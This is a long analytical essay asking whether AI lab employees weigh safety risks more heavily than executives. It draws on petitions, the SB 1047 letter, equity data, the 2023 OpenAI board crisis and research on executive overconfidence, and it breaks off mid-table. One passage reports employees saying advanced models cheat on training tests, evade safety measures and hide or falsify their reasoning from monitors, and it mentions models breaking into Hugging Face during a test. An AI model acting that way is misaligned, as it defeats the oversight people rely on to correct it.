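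The few executives who commented were milder than the most alarmed employees. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary, although she wanted the tools ready. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would voluntarily begin designing such mechanisms. These comments are weak evidence of a difference between ranks, because only about 6% of signers commented, executives have more reason to choose their words carefully, and many employees were as measured as Song.

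Leo Gao of OpenAI, who guessed that most of his colleagues do not take extinction seriously, wrote one of the starkest comments, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI). On the first day, 3.2% of OpenAI's staff signed the petition. That is consistent with his guess, but also with half the staff sharing his concern and never having seen the petition.

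Signing a petition is also easier than many other ways of acting on a belief. Coxon was on the first-day list with 532 others from Anthropic. Six weeks later he resigned, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", while most of the others presumably stayed. Someone reading only the petition could not have told him apart from a colleague who signed it and forgot about it.

### A bill that several employers opposed

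Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied bluntly to the petition's senior signers: "It is their company. They could just stop." His reply points to the main weakness of using the petition to test preferences. The companies would not have had to do anything until a government acted on the request, so executives could support it without giving up any speed or revenue. The reply is a little unfair to an engineer who signed, though, and it leaves out the signers' argument that slowing down alone achieves little.

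The dispute over SB 1047, a California bill, was a better test. The bill would have required companies that train the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious failures. The legislature passed it in August 2024. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

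Their employers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

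This is much clearer evidence of a split at OpenAI, Google and Meta than the 2026 petition is. Some employees wanted a binding rule that their own executives were trying to stop, and current staff who signed took a public position against their employer, as did the signers of the 2026 letters on military use. At Anthropic and xAI, the signers and the chief executive were on roughly the same side, so whether employees disagreed with management depended a good deal on which company they worked for.

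The letter still doesn't show what most employees thought. Just over 100 people signed it, a small number even for the much smaller labs of 2024, and some had already left, so they didn't risk upsetting a manager. Employees who agreed with OpenAI's position had little reason to write their own letter, since the company had already written one. The dispute was also partly about the right kind of law, and an executive who would accept the same tests under a federal statute may not care less about safety than an engineer who supported the state bill.

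The credibility of that explanation depends on what a company does about other rules. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, responded to the labs' warnings in September 2026 by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI was supporting a slowdown mechanism that did not yet exist while resisting audits that might have applied to it much sooner. No comparable staff letter shows whether OpenAI's employees supported those audits.

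### What employees told Axios in November 2026

In anonymous interviews, people can voice criticism that few would put in a petition. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

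The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models have become better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

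Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. People inside the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would avoid some of the dangers of a public release, such as criminals using the model, but staff would still be giving powerful models access to the company's own systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of them had never been released.

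Employees with direct knowledge of the issue said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This is the most direct support so far for the view that employees worry more than the people above them. The employees were criticizing executives' beliefs as well as their incentives, and this criticism fits poorly with some of what those executives had been saying. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring models well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November Altman publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

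The critics could still be right. An executive may describe a danger accurately in an essay and then give it too little weight as a release date approaches. The employees might also have had other executives in mind, since the article names none. Much of their complaint was a prediction about what executives would do, which nobody could check at the time.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also mentioned Anthropic's recent delays to training. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that many employees doubted the models could be safely released.

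The sources' anonymity limits how much the article can show. The two companies had about 16,000 staff between them on LinkedIn in July, so the two dozen sources would be roughly one in 600 employees even if all of them worked there, and some did not. Readers can't tell how many were safety staff, how many held each view, or whether the "multiple" employees who called executives out of touch were three people or fifteen. As with the government-commissioned report, the most worried employees were probably the most likely to talk. When the sources described what "many employees" believed, they were partly guessing about their colleagues.

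The comparison with executives is also lopsided. Axios did not name the employees, so they could speak candidly, but it presented the companies' leaders through public posts and spokespeople. Some executives may have the same doubts in private, and one or two could be among the anonymous sources.

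## Are employees less tied to the share price than executives?

The employees who told Axios that executives would choose profits over safety also stand to gain from those profits. Five days before the Axios article came out, Anthropic went public in an offering that made its average employee worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). Holdings of that size cast some doubt on the Brookings author's view that employees have less reason than leaders to maximise the stock's value.

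### What employees own

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of equity when trading began, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Fore reported that at least 400 early hires were worth $100 million or more, so they alone held at least $40 billion. If the $232 billion also includes the founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion at the offering price, everyone else averaged about $17 million. Anthropic has grown quickly, and someone who joined in 2026 presumably has much less.

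Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff now cost it over $100,000 per person per month. Staff costs usually include the value of equity grants, so this figure isn't what employees take home in cash.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). This is one year's pay, so it can't be compared directly with the $44 million that Anthropic's staff had built up over several years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts OpenAI's average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public. OpenAI's stock pay came to 46% of its revenue, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Meta. OpenAI told investors that it expected stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030,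 according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

Employees of Google DeepMind own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. A three-month delay to one AI model should therefore affect their wealth less than it would affect the wealth of Anthropic employees with as much stock. The same goes for AI researchers at Meta. How closely employees' wealth follows AI releases depends on their employer as well as their rank.

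### When employees can sell

OpenAI has run several tender offers, so its staff have less to lose if they upset the company. Employees sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out about $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

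Some employees chose not to sell. 金融界 reported that investors wanted to buy $5–6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff earlier in 2026, but the staff sold less, perhaps because they expected a better price after the public offering. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its own offering in June 2026, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, so its employees may now be making the same calculation. Employees who turn down a chance to sell have chosen to stay tied to the share price, although taxes or optimism could also explain their decision.

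OpenAI has also dropped the six-month wait before a recruit's equity starts to vest, according to Particle.news. The company was trying to fend off recruiters from Meta, but the change also lets a new employee who dislikes what she sees leave in her first months with some equity.

Anthropic's public offering came with a lock-up, a period in which shareholders agree not to sell. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), it lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders, with some shares released earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found in the prospectus that current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion, roughly a ninth of what employees reportedly held.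 *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) similarly reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

In the meantime they can do little about a falling price. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An engineer with 100,000 locked shares would have seen their value fall from $11.2 million to $8.2 million in four trading days. She would have good reason to hope that no safety scandal broke before spring. But a lock-up gives her less reason to stay than unvested equity would, because an employee who resigns normally keeps her vested shares and can sell them when the lock-up ends.

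Large equity grants may also change who joins. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public offering, and that Amodei was concerned about people coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source. Researchers also said they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. But if a growing proportion of recruits come for the money, a lab's staff could become more attached to the share price even if its pay structure stays the same.

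### What executives own

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no equity in the company and a salary of $76,000 in February 2026, Fortune reported. By that measure, almost any OpenAI engineer had a larger financial stake in the company's valuation than he did. If Altman had no OpenAI shares, they can't explain his decisions, and he doesn't fit the theory that executives care less about safety because they own more. He has had indirect interests, since he was a large shareholder in Reddit when it agreed to supply OpenAI with data in 2024, and he may also want OpenAI to win for reasons other than money.

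Anthropic is much closer to the usual picture, in which executives own far more stock than employees. Seven founders, including Amodei, each owned about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion, some 450 times the average employee's. The stakes are nearly identical because Anthropic has a policy of internal pay parity, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Novaknown reported that each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. That was only about 1.4% of each founder's stake, but it was enough that none of them need worry about money again, whatever happens to Anthropic.

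All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes reported that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. At the offering price, a founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

The pledge could strengthen the founders' tie to the share price rather than loosen it. A second billion dollars adds very little to anyone's comfort, but a charity that buys malaria nets can probably do nearly as much good with its second billion as with its first. A founder who really means to give the money away therefore has a reason to care about every extra dollar, even after having more than they could spend on themselves.

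Many employees also have a charitable reason to care about the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in an equity donation scheme, and they have pledged an estimated $23 billion. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares thus directs 40,000 to charity, worth $3.3 million at the offering price, and a 5% fall would cost her chosen causes about $166,000. She may well worry about AI and give to AI safety research, but she would still have an unselfish reason to dislike a delay that lowered the share price.

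At Anthropic, voting power is not very closely tied to wealth. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share that has no economic value, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Sataua (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. Other employees also receive a special class of stock with no economic value, but it lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

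Those votes could matter a great deal if the founders and employees wanted to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that together they can (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Unlike the trustees, those employees own billions of dollars of the company's shares.

### What a 5% fall costs an engineer and a founder

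Suppose a lab delays a model for safety reasons and loses 5% of its value. An engineer there has $4.5 million, of which $4 million is equity in the lab. A founder has $4.2 billion, of which $4 billion is equity.

| | Engineer | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in the lab | $4 million | $4 billion |
| Total wealth | $4.5 million | $4.2 billion |
| Loss from the delay | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Loss as a share of wealth | 4.4% | 4.8% |
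| Wealth left if the equity became worthless | $500,000 | $200 million |

The founder loses a thousand times as much money as the engineer, so employees do have less at stake in dollar terms. But the two lose almost the same percentage of their wealth. That percentage is 5% times the fraction of their wealth held in the company, which is 89% for the engineer and 95% for the founder. An engineer who owned a house and had sold some shares would lose a smaller percentage, and one whose only asset was her equity would lose the full 5%.

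Which measure matters depends on what people want the money for. The engineer might have planned to spend the $200,000 on a house deposit or a few years off work, while the founder will live much the same way with $4 billion as with $4.2 billion. If people mainly want money to spend on themselves, the engineer probably has the stronger reason to oppose the delay. But a founder who wants to give the money away or stay ahead of other billionaires has the stronger reason.

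The bottom row of the table shows a larger difference. If the company collapsed, the founder would still be very rich, while the engineer would have to go on working. This could make the engineer more nervous about a reckless release that might destroy the company, but also about anything else that could do so, including a public dispute over safety.

Equity gives its owner some reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that the delay lowers the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, as in the case of Mira and Tom, and that the accident would make the shares worthless. Waiting then saves shareholders 1% of the company's value on average but costs them 5%. An engineer or founder who considered only the average value of her shares would release the model now. She would wait only if the delay cut the risk by more than five percentage points. This calculation also leaves out harm to everyone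 outside the company, which is most of what worries people who are concerned about AI.

### Evidence from other industries

Finance and management researchers have studied how equity affects behaviour at ordinary companies, mostly by comparing companies that pay people differently. Other differences between those companies could explain part of the results.

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied US companies accused of misreporting their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to employees below the top executives during the alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations. The researchers' explanation is that employees with options have something to lose when bad news comes out, and that managers may know this.

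The study is consistent with the idea that equity keeps employees quiet, but it can't prove that any particular employee stayed silent for the money. When a company inflates its profits, its share price also rises, which makes options an attractive way to pay people whether or not managers are thinking about whistleblowers.

*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, compared chief executives' pay with product recalls at companies in industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have recalls. The paper suggests that options make chief executives less cautious, because an option's owner shares in the gains from a gamble but not in all of the losses.

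For example, an option to buy a share at $83 makes its owner $37 if the price rises to $120. If the price falls to $60 in a disappointing year or to $20 in a disaster, the owner makes nothing, so the disaster is no worse for them financially than the disappointing year. Someone who already owned a share when the price was $83 would lose $23 in the disappointing year and $63 in the disaster.

This result may not apply well to the people who run Anthropic. In Lichtenberg's figures, options made up less than 1% of the founders' holdings, and almost all the rest was shares, which lose value in a disaster. The link between options and recalls was also weaker for chief executives who had founded their companies. The result might apply better to recently hired executives or employees whose options are priced near the current value of the shares. An early employee who can buy shares at $1 is in almost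 the same position as a shareholder, since she has nearly the whole share price to lose.

*Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Francesco Bova and co-authors, 2015) found that companies tended to take less risk when employees below executive level owned more of their stock. A likely reason is that these employees could lose both their savings and their wages if a gamble failed, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would lose little.

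This seems to conflict with the study of whistleblowing, because Bova and co-authors linked employee stock ownership to a more careful company, while Call and colleagues linked employee stock options to helping hide a problem. The type of equity may explain part of the difference. Xin Chang and colleagues found in *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (2015) that companies which gave ordinary employees more options also innovated more, apparently because options encouraged employees to take risks.

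The two results are also compatible if employees just want to protect the value of what they own. That motive would lead them to avoid a dangerous gamble, but it could also lead them to keep quiet after something has gone wrong. An engineer at an AI lab might argue hard in a meeting against releasing a model she thought was faulty, then say nothing to a regulator once it was out.

In the study by Bova and co-authors, corporate risk means risk to the company. An AI lab could put other people in great danger without much risk to its share price, for example by releasing a model that slightly raised the chance of a pandemic that nobody could trace to the lab. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that owning stock would make employees careful about that sort of harm.

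### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

The events of November 2023 at OpenAI are the best-known test of what a lab's employees do when money, loyalty and oversight conflict. A nonprofit then controlled the company, and its board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to investors. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who held no equity in the company.

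On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their public statement gave almost no explanation beyond the charge that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company a few hours later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Several senior researchers resigned that night, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

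Employees and investors spent the weekend asking why Altman had been dismissed and calling for his return. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff on Saturday that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices, and described a breakdown in communication. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Shear also wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

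Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. The signers said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee, and complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. Microsoft's chief technology officer then said publicly that the company would match their pay.

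About 500 people had signed the letter when it first appeared, and more than 700 had by the end of the day. OpenAI had 770 employees that month, according to Sherwood News, so over 90% of them signed. The signers included Murati, Lightcap and Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The board had given in to employees within five days of firing him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

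### Why did almost everyone sign?

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Before the crisis, OpenAI had been arranging a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value at the start of the year. News reports during the crisis described the sale as in danger, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

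An employee who cared only about money would therefore have wanted Altman back. Microsoft's promise to match pay made threatening to leave less financially risky, but a job there could hardly have replaced a stake in a company whose value had just tripled. That December, Business Insider quoted an anonymous employee who said that staff did not really want to work at Microsoft, and that longtime colleagues with the most money at stake had drafted the letter and called others late on Sunday to urge them to sign. This is one person's account, but it is the most direct evidence that equity drove the campaign.

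Financial interest doesn't explain everyone's behaviour equally well. Employees who had joined a few months earlier presumably had little vested equity to sell, but at least some of them must have signed the letter, because almost everyone did. Sutskever owned part of the company but initially voted to dismiss Altman. Altman, whose job was at stake, had no equity of his own.

Loyalty could also explain the signatures. Many employees had joined because of Altman or Brockman and had just spent a year working on ChatGPT, the most successful product in the industry. Over the weekend they posted hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" all over social media. The list doesn't show who signed because they admired Altman and who signed because they wanted to sell shares.

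Peer pressure probably grew as more people signed. The first few signers took a risk because they were threatening a board that could dismiss them. Once 600 colleagues had signed, the risk was in not signing, especially if Altman came back. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that some employees were afraid to go against him, and that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless he returned at once. She had lost her board seat in the dispute and had reason to defend the board's decision, but such fears would explain why almost everyone eventually signed.

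The board made all of these pressures harder to resist by telling staff much less than it knew. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said much of his evidence came from Murati.

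Employees saw none of this before they signed. The board had given them one vague sentence, and Lightcap and Shear had both assured them that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Sutskever also testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly about it either way. If the other directors expected the same, they may have seen no need to win employees over until it was too late.

Later accounts disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both could be right, because a board that can't trust its chief executive's statements about safety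 has a safety problem even if no particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but it was working for directors who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

Murati's case suggests that a signature on the letter demanding Altman's return is weak evidence of the signer's motives. If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, she signed it after supplying much of the case against Altman. She may have thought that the company would fall apart without him. An employee concerned about safety could reasonably have signed for the same reason. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit board would have overseen a company with almost no staff, and the same people would have built the same models for an ordinary corporation.

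Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, sided with the employees and publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later he resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

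## Do power and ego lead executives to discount danger?

Altman had no equity in OpenAI when Leike accused the company of putting products first, so share prices can't fully explain how executives weigh danger. The Brookings author's other explanation is ego. That term is too vague to measure, but psychologists and management researchers have studied several things it might mean. One is overconfidence, which is having a higher opinion of one's judgement or prospects than the facts support. Another is narcissism, which is inflated self-regard combined with a need for admiration. Researchers have also tested whether power makes people bolder and whether people find it harder to abandon a course they chose themselves.

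Almost none of this research involves AI labs, and most of it measures business decisions such as acquisitions. It can show that executives are prone to a certain kind of mistake, but not that a particular executive is making it.

### Overconfident chief executives

Chief executives are unlikely to describe themselves as overconfident, so Malmendier and Tate (2004) judged overconfidence by how the heads of Forbes 500 companies handled their own stock options (*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*). Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy shares at $20 and they now trade at $50. She already depends on the company for her salary and reputation, so if she were cautious, she would use the option, sell the shares and invest the $30 gain per share elsewhere. If she keeps holding such options year after year, she presumably expects the price to keep rising.

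Companies whose chief executives behaved this way tied their investment more closely to the cash they had on hand. Malmendier and Tate's explanation is that overconfident executives overestimate the returns on their own projects and think outside investors undervalue the company, so they spend too much when they have cash and too little when they would have to raise it. In a 2008 paper, the two economists found that the odds of a company making an acquisition were 65% higher if its chief executive was overconfident by this kind of measure.

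The measure has a serious weakness because people also hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. They may want to put off a tax bill, enjoy risk or know something good about the company. Bayat's *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence* followed executives who changed companies, since a personal trait should move with them, and concluded that holding options does not reflect overconfidence. A similar measure would also label many employees overconfident, including the Anthropic staff who turned down a chance to sell shares earlier in 2026, though they may have been right about the price.

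Even if the measure works, it doesn't predict that overconfident executives always expand too fast. Malmendier and Tate (2015) call equating hubris with overinvestment a pitfall. In their theory, an overconfident executive who needs outside money invests too little, and AI labs depend heavily on outside money. Overestimating a project's profits is also different from underestimating the harm it could do to strangers.

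Research on founders is more relevant to AI labs, because co-founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders with hired chief executives at large American companies. Founders were more optimistic on all four measures, which were the tone of their tweets, the tone of their earnings calls, the accuracy of their profit forecasts and their handling of stock options. Tone is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a chief executive's job includes sounding hopeful. Forecasts that turn out too high are stronger evidence because they are actual errors.

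Some of the founders' confidence may have been justified. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that companies run by their founders spent more on research and equipment. An investor who bought shares in all of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by about 8% a year. But people harmed by one failed bet on a dangerous technology can't spread their risk over many companies, as that investor could.

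### Narcissism and swings in performance

Few chief executives would sit a personality test, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick measured narcissism indirectly in *It's all about me* (2007). They scored 111 chief executives who ran computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004 on how prominent their photograph was in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured them, how often they said "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive.

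David Burkus' *Is A Narcissistic CEO Good For Your Organization?* (2010) quotes a finding that companies whose chief executives scored higher on narcissism changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, both good and bad. On average, they performed neither better nor worse than other companies. For safety, the swings matter more than the average, because an unusually careful year at a lab would not make up for a catastrophe caused in an unusually reckless one.

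In a follow-up, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) found that recent success and public praise both made chief executives bolder. The more narcissistic ones paid less attention than others to their company's performance and more to praise. If the same is true of safety, awards and flattering profiles might embolden a narcissistic executive even while test results were getting worse.

These measures are indirect. A publicity department may choose the photograph and a board sets the pay, so the score partly reflects how a company treats its chief executive. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a board that wants bold acquisitions may hire a showy person to make them.

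### Does power itself make people take risks?

A promotion might change how someone thinks about danger. *Power, optimism, and risk‐taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies that support this idea. People who felt more powerful, or who had been prompted to think about power, were more optimistic about risks and readier to take them. In one study they were more inclined to have unprotected sex, and in another they revealed more about their interests in a negotiation. Anderson and Galinsky reported that the effect came from seeing the risks as smaller rather than from a greater belief in their own abilities, and that it weakened when powerful people felt responsible for others.

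The participants were students, according to a press release on Newswise, which nonetheless extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives. In many experiments of this kind, participants write about a time when they had power over someone. They may guess how the researchers expect a powerful person to behave, and act that way.

Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested that worry on 1,632 people. Some did the usual exercise of writing about a time they had power. Others were given a little real power: they divided lottery tickets among five other participants and could keep none for themselves. Power slightly raised people's stated willingness to take risks, but had no significant effect on either of two choices in which they could win or lose real money.

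This result undermines the claim that a brief feeling of power makes people reckless. It is weaker evidence about the effects of running a company for ten years, surrounded by people whose careers depend on one's approval. Dividing lottery tickets for a few minutes resembles that experience about as little as remembering a past job as a shift manager does.

Reluctance to reverse course has better experimental support. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played a manager who funds one division of a company and later learns that it has done badly. Students who had picked the division themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with a little over $9 million from those who had inherited the choice. This supports the Brookings author's view that employees find it easier to admit a mistake, but only when the decision was not theirs.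 An engineer who spent two years on a training method may be just as attached to it as the executive who paid for it.

AI executives have reversed themselves in public. Altman asked for licences, then opposed mandatory approval, then called for a slowdown, and Amodei paused releases that Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to make. Pride in earlier statements evidently didn't stop either of them. But both are still building advanced AI, the commitment that would be hardest for them to give up.

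### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

If power or pride leads people to discount danger, managers in other hazardous work should rate the danger lower than the people below them do. The best-known case is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

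The gap is easier to grasp over a whole programme. If *p* is the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight, the chance of losing at least one in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| | Engineers (1 in 100) | Management (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loss in 25 flights | 22.2% | 0.025% |
| At least one loss in 50 flights | 39.5% | 0.05% |

*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. A loss by then was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's, so the accident was strong evidence that the engineers were closer to the truth.

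The engineers were still too optimistic. NASA later used what it had learned from its accidents to re-estimate the risk of the early Shuttle flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces an estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of a loss. A news report on the space-history site collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On the collectSPACE figures, the chance of completing all 25 flights without a loss was only about 6%. The engineers had underestimated the danger roughly tenfold, and management roughly ten-thousandfold.

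Feynman's evidence was also weaker than its fame suggests. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then said "100 percent", and when Feynman pressed him, gave the chance of failure as 1 in 100,000. He was a middle manager with an engineering background, not one of NASA's leaders. Management's figure for the whole Shuttle is uncertain too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director later put the agency's estimate before the accident at 1 in 10,000.

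Such a gap could have at least three causes. Ego may make managers too sure of themselves or their organisation. They may be misinformed because bad news gets softened or lost on its way up. Or they may have incentives to believe or state a low number, whatever they have heard.

Feynman considered the last two. He thought NASA's management might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed its own figure because it hardly communicated with its engineers. In the lecture he combined them. NASA had promised Congress a cheap Shuttle that would fly often, and he suspected its leaders preferred not to hear from engineers that this was impossible. If they didn't hear it, they could keep making the promise more or less honestly. He admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

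Feynman found a gap between engineers and managers on the Shuttle's engines but not on its flight software. For the software, an independent group looked for faults in the programmers' work as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found in testing as serious. NASA ran both operations under the same pressure from Congress, so a procedure that forced bad news into the open explains the difference better than general arrogance at the top of the agency.

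The second detail concerns Robert Lund, an engineering executive at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rocket that failed. Lund at first opposed the launch, but he changed his mind after someone urged him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering hat. He had the same information and personality as an hour earlier, but he now saw his role differently and faced pressure from NASA, his company's customer. His case fits the incentives explanation much better than either of the other two.

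### Hospitals and Boeing

Hospital surveys have much larger samples. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals and counted the answers that were inconsistent with a good safety culture. After adjustment, the share of these "problematic" answers was 4.8 percentage points higher among frontline workers than among senior managers, or about 1.4 times as high. Supervisors were in between.

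That difference is modest, and far smaller than the Shuttle's factor of a thousand, but the gap was wide on fear of blame or punishment for mistakes. Among frontline staff, 33.8% of answers showed this fear, compared with 18.8% among senior managers, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*. The two groups were about equally likely to say they had come across unsafe care. So managers knew that things went wrong but underestimated how afraid their staff were of saying so.

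The gap also depended on profession. Here are the shares of problematic answers for nurses and doctors:

| | Frontline staff | Senior managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
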